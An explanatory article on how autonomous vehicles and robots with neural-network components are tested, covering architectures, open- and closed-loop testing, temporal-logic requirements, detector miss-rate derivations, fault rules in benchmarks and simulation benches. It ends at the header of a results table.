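# Testing Autonomous Vehicles and Robots That Contain Learned Components

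## How learned components fit into vehicles and robots

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver for some or all of a journey. Autonomous robots similarly control their own arms, legs, wheels or rotors. Most of these machines now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. A learned component is usually a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts these values so that the program's outputs match a collection of examples. Neural networks find pedestrians in camera images, predict where other cars will go and, in some vehicles, choose the path.

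These vehicles already carry passengers on a large scale. The American robotaxi company Waymo had passed 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Testing them is awkward because a developer can measure a network's error rate on a dataset in an afternoon, but the public cares about how often the vehicle crashes, and no simple rule converts one number into the other.

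### One camera frame through a modular system

For more than two decades, most developers built driving systems as a chain of modules, each with its own job (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as a car approaches. The car's front camera takes an image, and at the same moment its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, records a cloud of points.

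Perception comes first. A detector draws labelled boxes around the van and the pedestrian, and the lidar points supply the distances. The module's output amounts to "pedestrian, 22 metres ahead, 1.5 metres to the right". Perception also estimates the car's own position, usually by combining satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar with a detailed map. Prediction uses the pedestrian's position in the current and preceding frames to forecast a path over the next few seconds. Planning then selects a yield manoeuvre and produces a trajectory, a list of positions and speeds for the car to follow. Control turns that trajectory into steering and brake commands. The chain runs again when the next image arrives a fraction of a second later.

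*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats prediction as part of planning, while Nebot and Berrio Perez give it its own module. A separate module suits testing better because a tester can score the forecasts separately from the planning.

Learned components are common in perception, at the start of this chain, and become rarer towards control, at the end. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who test driving systems. Of those who tested perception, 95.24% had modules that used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). In planning, deep learning and other machine learning each accounted for about 40%, and hand-written rules and state machines were still in use. In control, 62.5% of respondents described classical algorithms, such as the PID controller, which corrects the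 car based on how far it is from its target, how much that error has accumulated and how fast the error is changing.

The modular design lets engineers debug and replace parts one at a time, but it is weak where the modules connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that developers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that the planner works from a summary that omits much of what the sensors recorded. For example, a box labeled "pedestrian" doesn't include which way the person was looking.

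### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single trained model that maps sensor data to a planned path or to control commands. In the late 1980s, a neural network called ALVINN turned road images into steering commands, and in 2016 the chip company NVIDIA did the same with a modern network in real traffic. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the shift to end-to-end models as a commercial strategy to 2024, when Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network.

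Guan and colleagues call a driving system end-to-end if its developers optimise the whole of it for the final action or plan. Many current end-to-end designs still have recognisable internal stages. UniAD, an influential research model, detects and tracks objects, builds a map and forecasts motion, but its developers trained all of these stages to serve the final plan. A tester may therefore find something like a list of objects inside the model, but it is less useful than the list in a modular system because a correct list does not guarantee a safe action.

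Some vehicles combine the two designs. At a Tokyo industry event in September 2026, NVIDIA described a car computer that runs a classical stack and a reasoning model side by side, with an arbitration layer that chooses between their trajectories in real time (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026, a sponsored report in a Japanese business magazine). After a failure in such a car, an investigator would first have to determine which system's trajectory the car was following.

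Robots have the same architecture, though the terms differ. In a modular robot arm, perception estimates a cup's position and orientation, planning chooses a grasp and a path for the hand, and control drives the joint motors. The end-to-end counterpart is a learned policy, a network that maps camera images to movements.

### What testers measure, and against what

To score a detector, a tester needs ground truth, a record of what was really there. For recorded images, people usually create it by drawing boxes around objects by hand. A simulator supplies exact ground truth because it placed every object. The tester then matches the detector's boxes to the true ones and computes two fractions.

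- Precision is the share of reported objects that are real: true detections / (true detections + false alarms).
- Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reported: true detections / (true detections + misses).

If a set of video frames contains 100 pedestrian labels and the detector reports 95 pedestrians, of which 90 are real, its precision is 90/95, or about 95%, and its recall is 90%. Neither figure shows how the ten misses are distributed. The detector could have missed ten different people for one frame each, or one person for ten consecutive frames. In the second case, a car moving at 10 metres per second and processing ten frames per second would travel 10 metres without detecting that person.

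Ground truth is less certain for steering and planning than for detecting objects. A common substitute is what a human driver did at that moment, but Guan and colleagues note that a different path might have been just as safe or safer.

A scenario is a description of the place, the weather, the other road users and how they all move over time. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) represents a scenario as a list of 32 values covering the road, the vehicles, the weather and the surroundings, with rules that exclude impossible or illegal combinations. The operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. A driverless taxi that serves one part of one city has a narrow domain. Under the classification of the standards body SAE, only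 a system at Level 5, the top level, has an unlimited domain.

Tests can also be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system receives fixed, recorded inputs that its outputs do not change. In a closed-loop test, its actions move the vehicle and so determine its later inputs. Closed-loop tests can run in a simulator, on a road, or on a test bench that mixes simulated and real parts.

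### What feedback changes

This example uses invented numbers to compare two steering networks for a car that travels at 10 metres per second and records ten images a second. Each network outputs the direction the car should head. The biased network points half a degree too far right in every frame. The twitchy network is exact in nine frames out of ten and five degrees off in the tenth, alternating between left and right.

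On a recorded drive, the biased network and the twitchy one both have a mean absolute error of 0.5 degrees. Root mean square error, another common measure, gives extra weight to large errors. It is 0.5 degrees for the biased network and about 1.6 degrees for the twitchy one, so a tester who relied on it would choose the biased network.

When the twitchy network steers the car, its bad frame lasts a tenth of a second and moves the car about 9 centimetres sideways. Human drivers often drift that far, so the training data contain many views from that position, along with the steering that brings a car back to the centre. The network therefore corrects the error within a few frames. The biased network also pushes the car about 9 centimetres sideways, but it does so every second and always to the right. If its learned corrections are too weak to counter this push, the car is half a metre off centre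 after six seconds or so. Careful human drivers almost never recorded the road from there, so the network has little training data for that view. Its next error may be two degrees instead of half a degree, which speeds up the drift. The recorded test could not reveal this because a human was keeping the car in its lane when every image was taken.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the expected number of mistakes when a network trained to imitate an expert is in control. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured on the expert's own data. Over T steps of that data, the expected number of mistakes is Tε. When the network is in control, the expected number can be as high as T²ε, because one mistake may lead to unfamiliar situations where the network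 gets every later step wrong too. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100 steps (ten seconds of driving), the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 on the expert's data and up to 10 when the network drives.

A tighter upper limit is uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations that the network brings about, and u is the most damage that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Where recovery takes only a few steps, u is small and the damage grows in proportion to time rather than to its square. Both formulas are upper limits, and testers have to measure how close a given vehicle comes to them by experiment.

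Ul Haq and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop testing on three publicly available steering networks, using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Every large open-loop error went with a severe safety violation in closed loop. But many closed-loop violations came from networks whose open-loop errors looked small, because errors cannot accumulate when the inputs are fixed. The researchers also looked for conditions under which open-loop testing could replace closed-loop testing, and found none where the two agreed with a probability above 71%. The networks are old and small by present standards, but the way errors accumulate in closed loop does not depend on a network's age, and the same effect has since been observed on a real car.

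In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. They distorted its camera images or lidar points, first on recordings and then live while the car drove itself. One image filter barely changed the steering network's output on recordings, but the live run with the filter at its highest setting ended in a collision after 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops produced about eight times the average error, but the car still finished the route with the raindrops at their highest setting.

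The mismatch was just as clear in the same car's modular lidar system. Randomly removing lidar points left an average of only 74% of the original detections but caused no failures. Uniform noise left 94%, yet one run ended after a tenth of the route. The detector had briefly lost vehicles and then found them again, which the researchers think was enough to disrupt the planner. The detector used a hand-written clustering method rather than a neural network, so the problem comes from the feedback loop in driving and not only from learning. The 119 on-vehicle runs were spread over dozens of distortions, so chance may have affected any single result, but it is less likely to explain the general pattern.

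Many errors in individual modules do not make the whole system fail. *MoDitector* (2025), which presents a method for generating tests aimed at particular modules, added random noise to the outputs of perception, prediction and planning in turn. The noise seldom caused a system failure unless it was extreme. This fits the example above, since random errors tend to cancel out from one frame to the next, while a steady bias does not.

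Open-loop scores still have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving models on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores planned paths on real recordings for safety and progress, while Bench2Drive has the model drive in a simulator. The two rankings correlated at 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. Some models still changed places, including cautious ones that did well on recordings but lost points in the simulator for driving too slowly. Eight models is a small sample, and although a ranking may help a developer choose between two planners, it doesn't show how often either will crash.

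Anyone testing a machine with a learned component therefore needs to find out how often the whole system fails and in which situations. They also need to find out how much of that failure is due to the learned component, as opposed to the sensors, the planner's safety margins, the controller or a situation that no driver could have handled. Regulators and safety managers need to know how often the system fails, while engineers need to know the causes so they can decide what to retrain or rewrite.

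### What testers do at present

The survey by Liao and colleagues gives some idea of how well current practice is set up to answer either question. They sent 5,200 emails, received 206 responses, kept the 90 that were complete and of good quality, and added 10 from a pilot round. Of these 100 people, 59% worked at research institutes, and about half were in China, the United States or Japan. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and through contributors to public code repositories, so the survey's percentages may not hold for the industry.

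Eighty respondents worked on modular systems and 20 on end-to-end ones. Sixty of the 80 (75%) tested individual modules, and 21 of those also tested the assembled system. The other 20 in the modular group tested only the assembled system. Some of the 39 who tested only modules presumably had colleagues who tested the assembled system. Still, only about a quarter of the modular group tested at both levels, which lets one person compare a module's errors with the system's failures.

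Black-box testing, in which the tester looks only at inputs and outputs, was the most common approach throughout. Sixty percent of module testers used it, as did 37 of the 41 people (90.24%) who tested whole modular systems. It works reasonably well for counting failures but poorly for explaining them. One respondent said the outcomes of system-level tests are easy to get, "but it is hard to find what part went wrong". Another complained that without feedback, it was hard to measure how a perception error affects the modules downstream.

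Published research tends to have the opposite focus from these respondents. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A survey of testing automated driving system*, observe that most earlier reviews concentrate on whole systems in simulators and overlook the differences between modules.

Testers have even fewer options for end-to-end models. Of the 20 people who tested these models, 65% used black-box methods and half used gray-box methods, which give a partial view of the model's workings, for instance by estimating which parts of an image most affected the output. Nobody reported white-box testing, which uses full access to those workings. This group was also the least satisfied, with 20% leaning towards the view that their current methods do not meet their requirements.

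## Stating what the system must do and what it needs from the learned component

The requirement "drive safely" is untestable because it does not define which runs count as failures. If a car stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian, one tester may pass it and another may fail it. A testable requirement settles such cases beforehand by specifying a measurable quantity, a limit and a period of time. Engineers can then derive the detector's requirements from the vehicle's.

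### Writing the requirement as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as speed or distance. Its smallest building block compares a quantity with a limit. Operators then state when the comparison must hold: G means "always" and F means "eventually", each within a given interval. If d(t) is the gap in metres between the car and an obstacle at time t, the requirement that the car never reaches the obstacle during a four-second run is:

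G[0,4] (d(t) > 0)

A run either satisfies or violates this formula, and the robustness value measures by how much. For a single comparison, the value is the margin, here d(t) − 0. For G it is the smallest margin in the interval, and for F the largest. For two requirements joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two values. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, trace STL to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic and the robustness value to a 2010 paper by Donzé and Maler.

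The table shows three runs of a simulated car approaching a standing pedestrian at 15 m/s. The car detects the pedestrian at time zero in run A, at 0.2 seconds in run B and at 0.4 seconds in run C. In each run, it starts braking at 6 m/s² half a second after detection.

| Time (s) | Gap in run A (m) | Gap in run B (m) | Gap in run C (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 |
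| 2 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| **Robustness value** | **5.0** | **2.0** | **−1.0** |

A negative gap means that the front of the car has passed the pedestrian's position, so run C is a collision at about 3.5 metres per second. Runs A and B both pass, but B comes 3 metres closer to failing. A search program can use that difference to guide its search towards failures. The result also depends on the limit chosen. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses an emergency-braking requirement that the distance always exceeds 5 metres. Under that formula, run B fails with a value of −3, and run A is exactly at the limit.

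The robustness value of an "always" formula depends only on the worst instant. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) formalised 19 driving objectives, mostly in STL. For the clearance between vehicles, they tried adding up all the violations in a run instead of taking the largest, which counts against a car that is slightly too close all the time. They then compared their rules' choices between pairs of trajectories with people's choices. Adding up the violations changed six of the rules' choices, while a different rewording, which required only the centre of the car to be on the correct side of the road, changed 69.

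The measured quantity can also stop changing just when severity starts to matter. The gap in the table is measured along the lane and can go below zero, but the ordinary distance between two outlines is zero in every collision, whether the car touches someone at walking pace or hits them at full speed. Chang and colleagues therefore score collisions by kinetic energy. For leaving the road, they add a distance term to the area of the car that is outside it, because that area stops growing once the whole car is off the road.

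A car that never moves keeps a gap of 31.3 metres and gets a better robustness value than any car in the table, so the requirement needs a second part, such as F[0,60] (the car is at its destination), joined to the first with "and".

### Choosing which events count as failures

Counting every collision against the tested car can penalize it for defects in the test. Many tests replay recorded traffic, and a recorded car following the tested car cannot brake if the tested car drives more slowly than the original driver did. *AETHER* (2026) reports 200 collisions under replay that were not the tested car's fault, across four driving models, and 98% of them were rear-end collisions. When the other traffic could react, these collisions fell by 28 per 100 paired runs, which eliminated most of them. Collisions that were the tested car's fault hardly changed.

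Benchmarks therefore often count only at-fault collisions. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan, a planning benchmark in which a car is at fault if it hits a stopped road user, something ahead of it, or a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes. It is not at fault if another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is stopped.

Benchmarks assign fault differently, so the same contact with a cyclist could count as a failure in one but not in another. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) starts from NAVSIM's criteria but also counts side contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the car's fault if the car is moving, and does not apply the rear-end exemption to a car that is reversing. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) counts any contact with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user as the car's fault.

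Counting only at-fault collisions can hide a car that brakes for no reason. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental pedestrian-braking system, treats this "ghost braking" as a potentially fatal hazard that the driver has no chance to counteract. If another car hits the braking car from behind, the at-fault count does not increase. In *AETHER*, only 6% of the blameless collisions followed braking harder than 4 m/s², so ghost braking was not the main cause there, but another system might do worse. It is better to report both counts.

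Near misses are more common than collisions, so a tester who counts them can learn something from fewer runs. The usual measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. But road users seldom keep their speed and direction for long, and a car can get a perfect score by leaving such large gaps that it obstructs traffic. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, stress the difference between an observed violation and a risk inferred from a measure like this.

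Counting traffic violations equally can penalise good driving. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane, nearly crossing into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it. They rank the rules so that avoiding a collision outweighs keeping to a lane. Each rule has a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In their four-rule example the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so one collision (8) counts for more than breaking all the other rules together (6). A ranking of this kind matched people's preferences between trajectories about 81% of the time. That is close to the best that can be expected in practice, because the median annotator agreed with the group's overall preference about 84% of the time.

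Failure to finish is the hardest event to weigh against the others. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a public leaderboard that used to multiply the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Suppose a car commits one infraction per kilometre and each one multiplies its score by 0.8. If it completes a 10-kilometre route, it scores 100 × 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7. If it stops after 5 kilometres, it scores 50 × 0.8⁵, or 16.4. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula encouraged entrants to end their runs early. A later version changed the penalty to favour finishing the route, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

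Another option is the success rate, the share of routes that a car completes without any infraction. A car gets no credit for stopping early, but *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the measure does not reflect how severe a failure was. The two measures can differ greatly for the same model. Zimmerlin and colleagues' model had a driving score of 84 out of 100 on Bench2Drive and a success rate of 67%.

### From the vehicle's requirement to the detector's

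Suppose the car must stop at least 5 metres short of any pedestrian standing in its lane. It travels at 15 m/s, reacts 0.5 seconds after a detection and brakes at 6 m/s².

- Distance covered during the delay: 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres.
- Braking distance: 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres.
- Stopping distance: 26.25 metres, or 31.25 metres with the margin.

The detector must therefore report the pedestrian by the time the car is 31.25 metres away, as it did in run A. If the pedestrian is visible from 45 metres, the car travels 13.75 metres before reaching that point, which takes about 0.9 seconds. A detector that processes ten frames per second has about nine frames in which to detect the pedestrian.

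The same arithmetic shows which tests are unfair. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, this car cannot stop in time however good its detector is. Li, Sifakis and colleagues use the term "false rejection" for failing a car in a situation beyond its normal capabilities. They also warn of "false acceptance", where the test is so easy that passing it proves little, such as crossing at a green light, which a reckless driver can do as easily as a careful one. A tester can still measure the severity of the collision in the 20-metre case, because prompt braking would cut the speed at impact from 15 to about 8.7 metres per second.

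Suppose that the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, it misses all nine frames about once in a billion approaches (0.1⁹). Suppose instead that it never detects one person in a thousand, perhaps because of unusual clothing, but works as before for everyone else. It then fails about once in a thousand approaches, a million times as often, yet its average recall falls only from 90% to 89.91%. On a test set of 10,000 labels, chance alone moves the measured recall by about 0.3 percentage points, so the tester would probably not notice the drop.

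The requirement must therefore limit runs of misses, not just average recall, and it should be stated per approach to a pedestrian rather than per frame. If the car may fail to brake in time for at most one pedestrian in a million, the detector may miss at most one pedestrian in a million for the entire stretch from 45 to 31.25 metres.

A detector could plausibly miss the same object for many frames in a row. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that misses are correlated over time because detection depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings, which change little from one frame to the next.

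In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked through a derivation of this kind for a lidar detector and a stopped car ahead. They start from a "hazardous misperception pattern", which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. Their car drives at up to 11.11 metres per second and processes ten frames a second. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption to its braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The car's tracker, which remembers objects between frames, drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash takes at least 14 misses.

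They then tested the detector on recorded frames. It missed a car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, they raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, so if misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more misses in one approach is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. Weighting these chances by how common each kind of scene is gives an overall limit of about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of that limit, largely because the researchers had so few crowded frames. More test data might have lowered the limit without any change to the detector.

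Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses in different frames are not independent for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later frame too. If one stopped car in a thousand went undetected in every frame, those misses alone would be ten times the calculated limit.

Their 14 misses need not be consecutive, but according to *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), standard STL cannot express the total time for which a condition holds. The paper adds an operator that sums the time steps at which the condition holds.

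Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applied similar reasoning to a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The aircraft may be moving at up to 15.43 metres per second, and the system has 12 images in which to find the sign. The safety target allows it to miss at most two signs in 10,000. Pai requires detections in six of the 12 images to confirm a sign and, assuming independent misses, derives a maximum miss rate of 10% per image. At exactly 10%, the system would fail to confirm about one sign in 20,000, which is well within the target.

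Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but argues that engineers can assume independence when setting the requirement if they verify the system on realistic, correlated images. That verification has to check the per-sign target as well, because a detector that failed to detect one sign in a thousand in every image of that sign could still meet the 10% per-image limit while missing the safety target by a factor of five.

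*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* includes a requirement that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. A separate requirement allows misses in up to 7% of images within 50 metres. If a detector missed pedestrians at that rate and its misses were independent, about 4% of sequences would contain more than one miss, which exceeds the 1% allowed. However, a detector could meet the sequence requirement and still miss one pedestrian in a hundred in every image, because the requirement doesn't limit misses in the remaining 1% of sequences.

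Engineers must also limit false alarms, because otherwise a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere would pass. The top-level rule in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is that the system brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" leads to the limits on misses, and the "only if" leads to a limit of one false detection per thousand images. This limit applies only when radar has found an object less than four seconds from a collision. If it applied all the time, it would allow one false detection every 100 seconds at ten images a second.

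### Why nobody can fully specify perception

All these requirements assume that someone knows whether a pedestrian was there. An engineer can write an exact rule for braking distance, but nobody can write one for deciding from pixel values whether an image shows a pedestrian. Dreossi and colleagues calculate that a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible values, and they note that researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for a learned component. In practice, labelled examples are used in place of a definition, according to *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023). Such a dataset covers only the cases someone collected, and the labels do not show which errors would be dangerous.

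Descriptions in words leave gaps too. The requirements in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* cover pedestrians of any size and appearance, but only upright ones, so a detector could meet them all and still miss someone who had fallen in the road.

Dreossi and colleagues address this difficulty by stating the formal requirement for the whole system. Engineers can check "the distance always exceeds 5 metres" against the simulator's ground truth, without defining a pedestrian in pixels. Detection errors then matter if they make the car violate the requirement. Engineers can derive a requirement for perception from this one, either as a limit on dangerous errors, as in the braking example, or as a formal contract between perception and the rest of the car.

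But the result depends on the rest of the car. At 20 metres per second, the car would need 43.3 metres to stop, or 48.3 metres including the margin. Since the pedestrian is visible only from 45 metres, no detector could meet the requirement, and the engineers would have to lower the speed or find a sensor with a better view. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* reduces this dependence by assuming only that the planner meets minimum standards of behaviour. An object is relevant if those standards would require the car to respond to it.

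Passing requirements down also relies on a complete list of dangerous situations. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. They caution that this assumes data on crashes with human drivers also apply to automated cars. That is questionable because a learned detector may fail where people rarely do, such as when a pedestrian wears an unusual costume.

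An end-to-end model may have no separate detector to which the requirement could apply. The formula for the whole vehicle still applies, because it refers only to the positions of the car and the pedestrian.

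## Choosing which parts of the test are simulated and which are real

An engineer who wants to know whether a car stops 5 metres short of a pedestrian can replay a recorded drive, run a simulator or put a real car on a track. Many benches combine these, and the usual labels, such as "vehicle in the loop", do not specify exactly what is real. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and described each bench by six parts:

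- Scenario: the road and conditions such as weather.
- Other actors: vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and how they behave.
- Perception inputs: the camera images, lidar points and other sensor data that the system receives.
- Localisation: the estimate of the car's own position and motion.
- Actuation: steering, brakes and throttle, and how the car moves in response.
- Computer and control software: the driving software and the hardware it runs on.

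Each part can be simulated, recorded or real. Some benches mix these within one part, for instance by drawing a virtual pedestrian into a real camera image. A bench can also leave a part out. Of the 235 studies, 105 had no localisation, 99 had no actuation and 92 had no control computer. Leaving these parts out is harmless when the test only runs a detector on stored images. But a closed-loop simulation without localisation normally gives the car its exact position, so the test misses any failure that starts with a wrong position estimate.

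A part needs to be real, or at least realistic, if the failure being tested for could start in it or pass through it. An engineer checking whether a detector misses pedestrians in low sun needs real images but not real brakes. Checking whether the detector runs too slowly on the car's own computer requires that computer, but the images can be simulated.

### Eight kinds of bench

This table shows a typical version of each bench. In the last column, "desktop" means the driving software runs on an ordinary computer or server instead of the car's own computer.

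| Bench | Scenario | Other actors | Perception inputs | Localisation | Actuation | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | None | Desktop |
| Game engine (CARLA) | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Desktop |
| Reconstructed scenes (AlpaSim) | Rebuilt from a recording | Usually recorded | Re-rendered from a recording | Simulated | Simulated | Desktop |
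| Generative world model | Recorded or simulated map | Recorded or simulated | Generated by a network | Simulated | Simulated | Desktop |
| Hardware in the loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real | Real |
| Mixed reality on a track | Real | Virtual, sometimes with real ones | Real, with virtual objects added | Real | Real | Real |
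| Scaled vehicle | Real, in miniature | Real, in miniature | Real | Real | Real, in miniature | Real or desktop |

The benches also differ in what they can show about a learned component and in what they cost.

| Bench | What it can reveal | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Misses, false alarms and poor forecasts on real sensor data | Everything that follows from the car's own actions | Lowest |
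| Game engine | How an error leads to a crash, with exact ground truth | Errors that only real images trigger | Low per run, but people must build the scenes |
| Reconstructed scenes | Whether a camera-based model recovers after drifting off the recorded path | Large departures from that path and, often, other drivers' reactions | Graphics processors, plus processing for every scene |
| Generative world model | Responses to weather and objects that nobody recorded | Whether the driving model or the generated image was at fault | Data-centre processors |
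| Hardware in the loop | Effects of slow processing, lost frames and memory errors | Whatever its simulator gets wrong | Moderate, but runs take real time |
| Vehicle in the loop | How real steering, braking and delays affect the result | Errors due to real light and sensor noise | High: a car, a test ground and staff |
| Mixed reality | Reactions to dangerous virtual road users against a real background | Physical contact, and errors due to the look of real road users | High, plus real-time image blending |
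| Scaled vehicle | The whole loop with real sensors, including crashes | Full-size speeds, weights and streets | Low to moderate |

Log replay stops being valid once the tested car would have driven differently from the recorded one. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) warned in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* that simulations based on datasets quickly become unrealistic when the car leaves its recorded path. *DriveE2E* (2025) presents a compromise in which other traffic follows its recorded movements while a simulator generates what the tested car sees, so the car can at least steer for itself.

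Reconstructed scenes keep more of the real images. Neural rendering fits a three-dimensional model to the images from one recorded drive, which can then be used to produce views from new positions. In Gaussian splatting, a common version, the model is made up of a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes how AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator for such scenes, re-renders the camera images at every step from the car's current position. AlpaSim uses a separate ground surface and map to check whether the car has collided with something or left the road.

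The reconstructions are faithful only near the original path, so AlpaSim keeps each drive within 4 metres of it, according to *Argus* (2026). That is wide enough to study a car drifting within its lane, but not one swerving across a wide junction. As an example of the hardware involved, *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) reports using four high-end consumer graphics cards to run an AlpaSim test of 60 scenarios, each about 20 seconds long.

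Even the simulated actuation can cause a failure. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, a production driver-assistance model, and tested it in 433 AlpaSim scenes. When they passed the model's plans directly to the simulator's controller, the car spun in 32 scenes. The plans required more braking than the brakes could deliver, and the controller, which had no penalty for steering, steered to compensate. A tester who saw only the spins could have wrongly concluded that the network steered badly.

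A generative world model produces the camera video with a network trained on driving footage, so it does not depend on a recording of a particular street. Waymo and Wayve have built such models. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. At each step, a simulator calculates where everything is and draws a diagram of lane lines and boxes. The model generates the next images from this diagram, its own earlier frames, and a text description of the weather and light. It can show rare sights, such as a mattress on top of a car.

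The generated image may not match the diagram. If the model draws a pedestrian too faintly and the detector misses it, the test counts the miss as the detector's error, even though the image caused it. OmniDreams also fixes other road users' paths in advance, so traffic can look realistic without reacting to the car. It needs one NVIDIA GB300 data-centre processor to generate one camera's images at 68 frames a second, and its fastest four-camera version uses 16.

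### How a hybrid bench works

A hardware-in-the-loop bench connects a simulator to the computer that the car would carry. It repeats four steps:

1. The simulator moves the virtual world forward and renders what each camera would see.
2. It sends the images to the car's computer in place of the real camera feed.
3. The driving software processes them on its own chip and outputs steering and braking commands.
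4. The commands go back to the simulator, which moves the virtual car.

A software-only simulator can stop its clock while the network computes, so processing time doesn't affect how well the virtual car drives. When the test uses the car's real computer, the simulation runs in real time and the virtual car keeps moving while the computer works. In the braking example from the previous section, the car approaches at 15 metres per second and stops 5 metres short of the pedestrian. If processing takes an extra 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 1.5 metres before braking and stops 3.5 metres short.

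The bench adds its own delay because rendering and sending an image takes time. Engineers need to measure this delay and compare it with a real camera's. Otherwise, they may fail a car because the bench was slow, or pass one because the bench delivered images faster than a camera would.

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on empty ground while its software receives images of a virtual street. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes such a test, using a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor. Motion-capture cameras measured the car's position about 100 times a second. The simulator placed a virtual car at the same position and rendered its view. The driving software chose a command based on that view, and the real car carried it out.

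For mixed reality, the simulator rendered only the virtual obstacles, and another program pasted them into the real camera image. For the depth sensor's data, the program kept the shorter of the real and virtual distances at each pixel, so that a virtual box could hide the real wall behind it.

Camera frames came every 50 milliseconds, and both benches had to finish each cycle before the next frame. Rendering took about 12.5 milliseconds and the driving software another 15 to 20, which left roughly 20 milliseconds for everything else. The researchers ran the driving software on a workstation in every setup to keep the delays comparable, so their results do not cover the effects of running it on an onboard computer.

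They compared these two benches with a pure simulation and with fully real runs. They tested two driving systems, an end-to-end network trained on real camera images and a modular system that used the depth sensor. On an easy course, both systems passed every run on every bench. The table shows the share of runs that failed on a harder course, which had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and in a second room that the network had not seen in training.

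| System and course | Fully real | Pure simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
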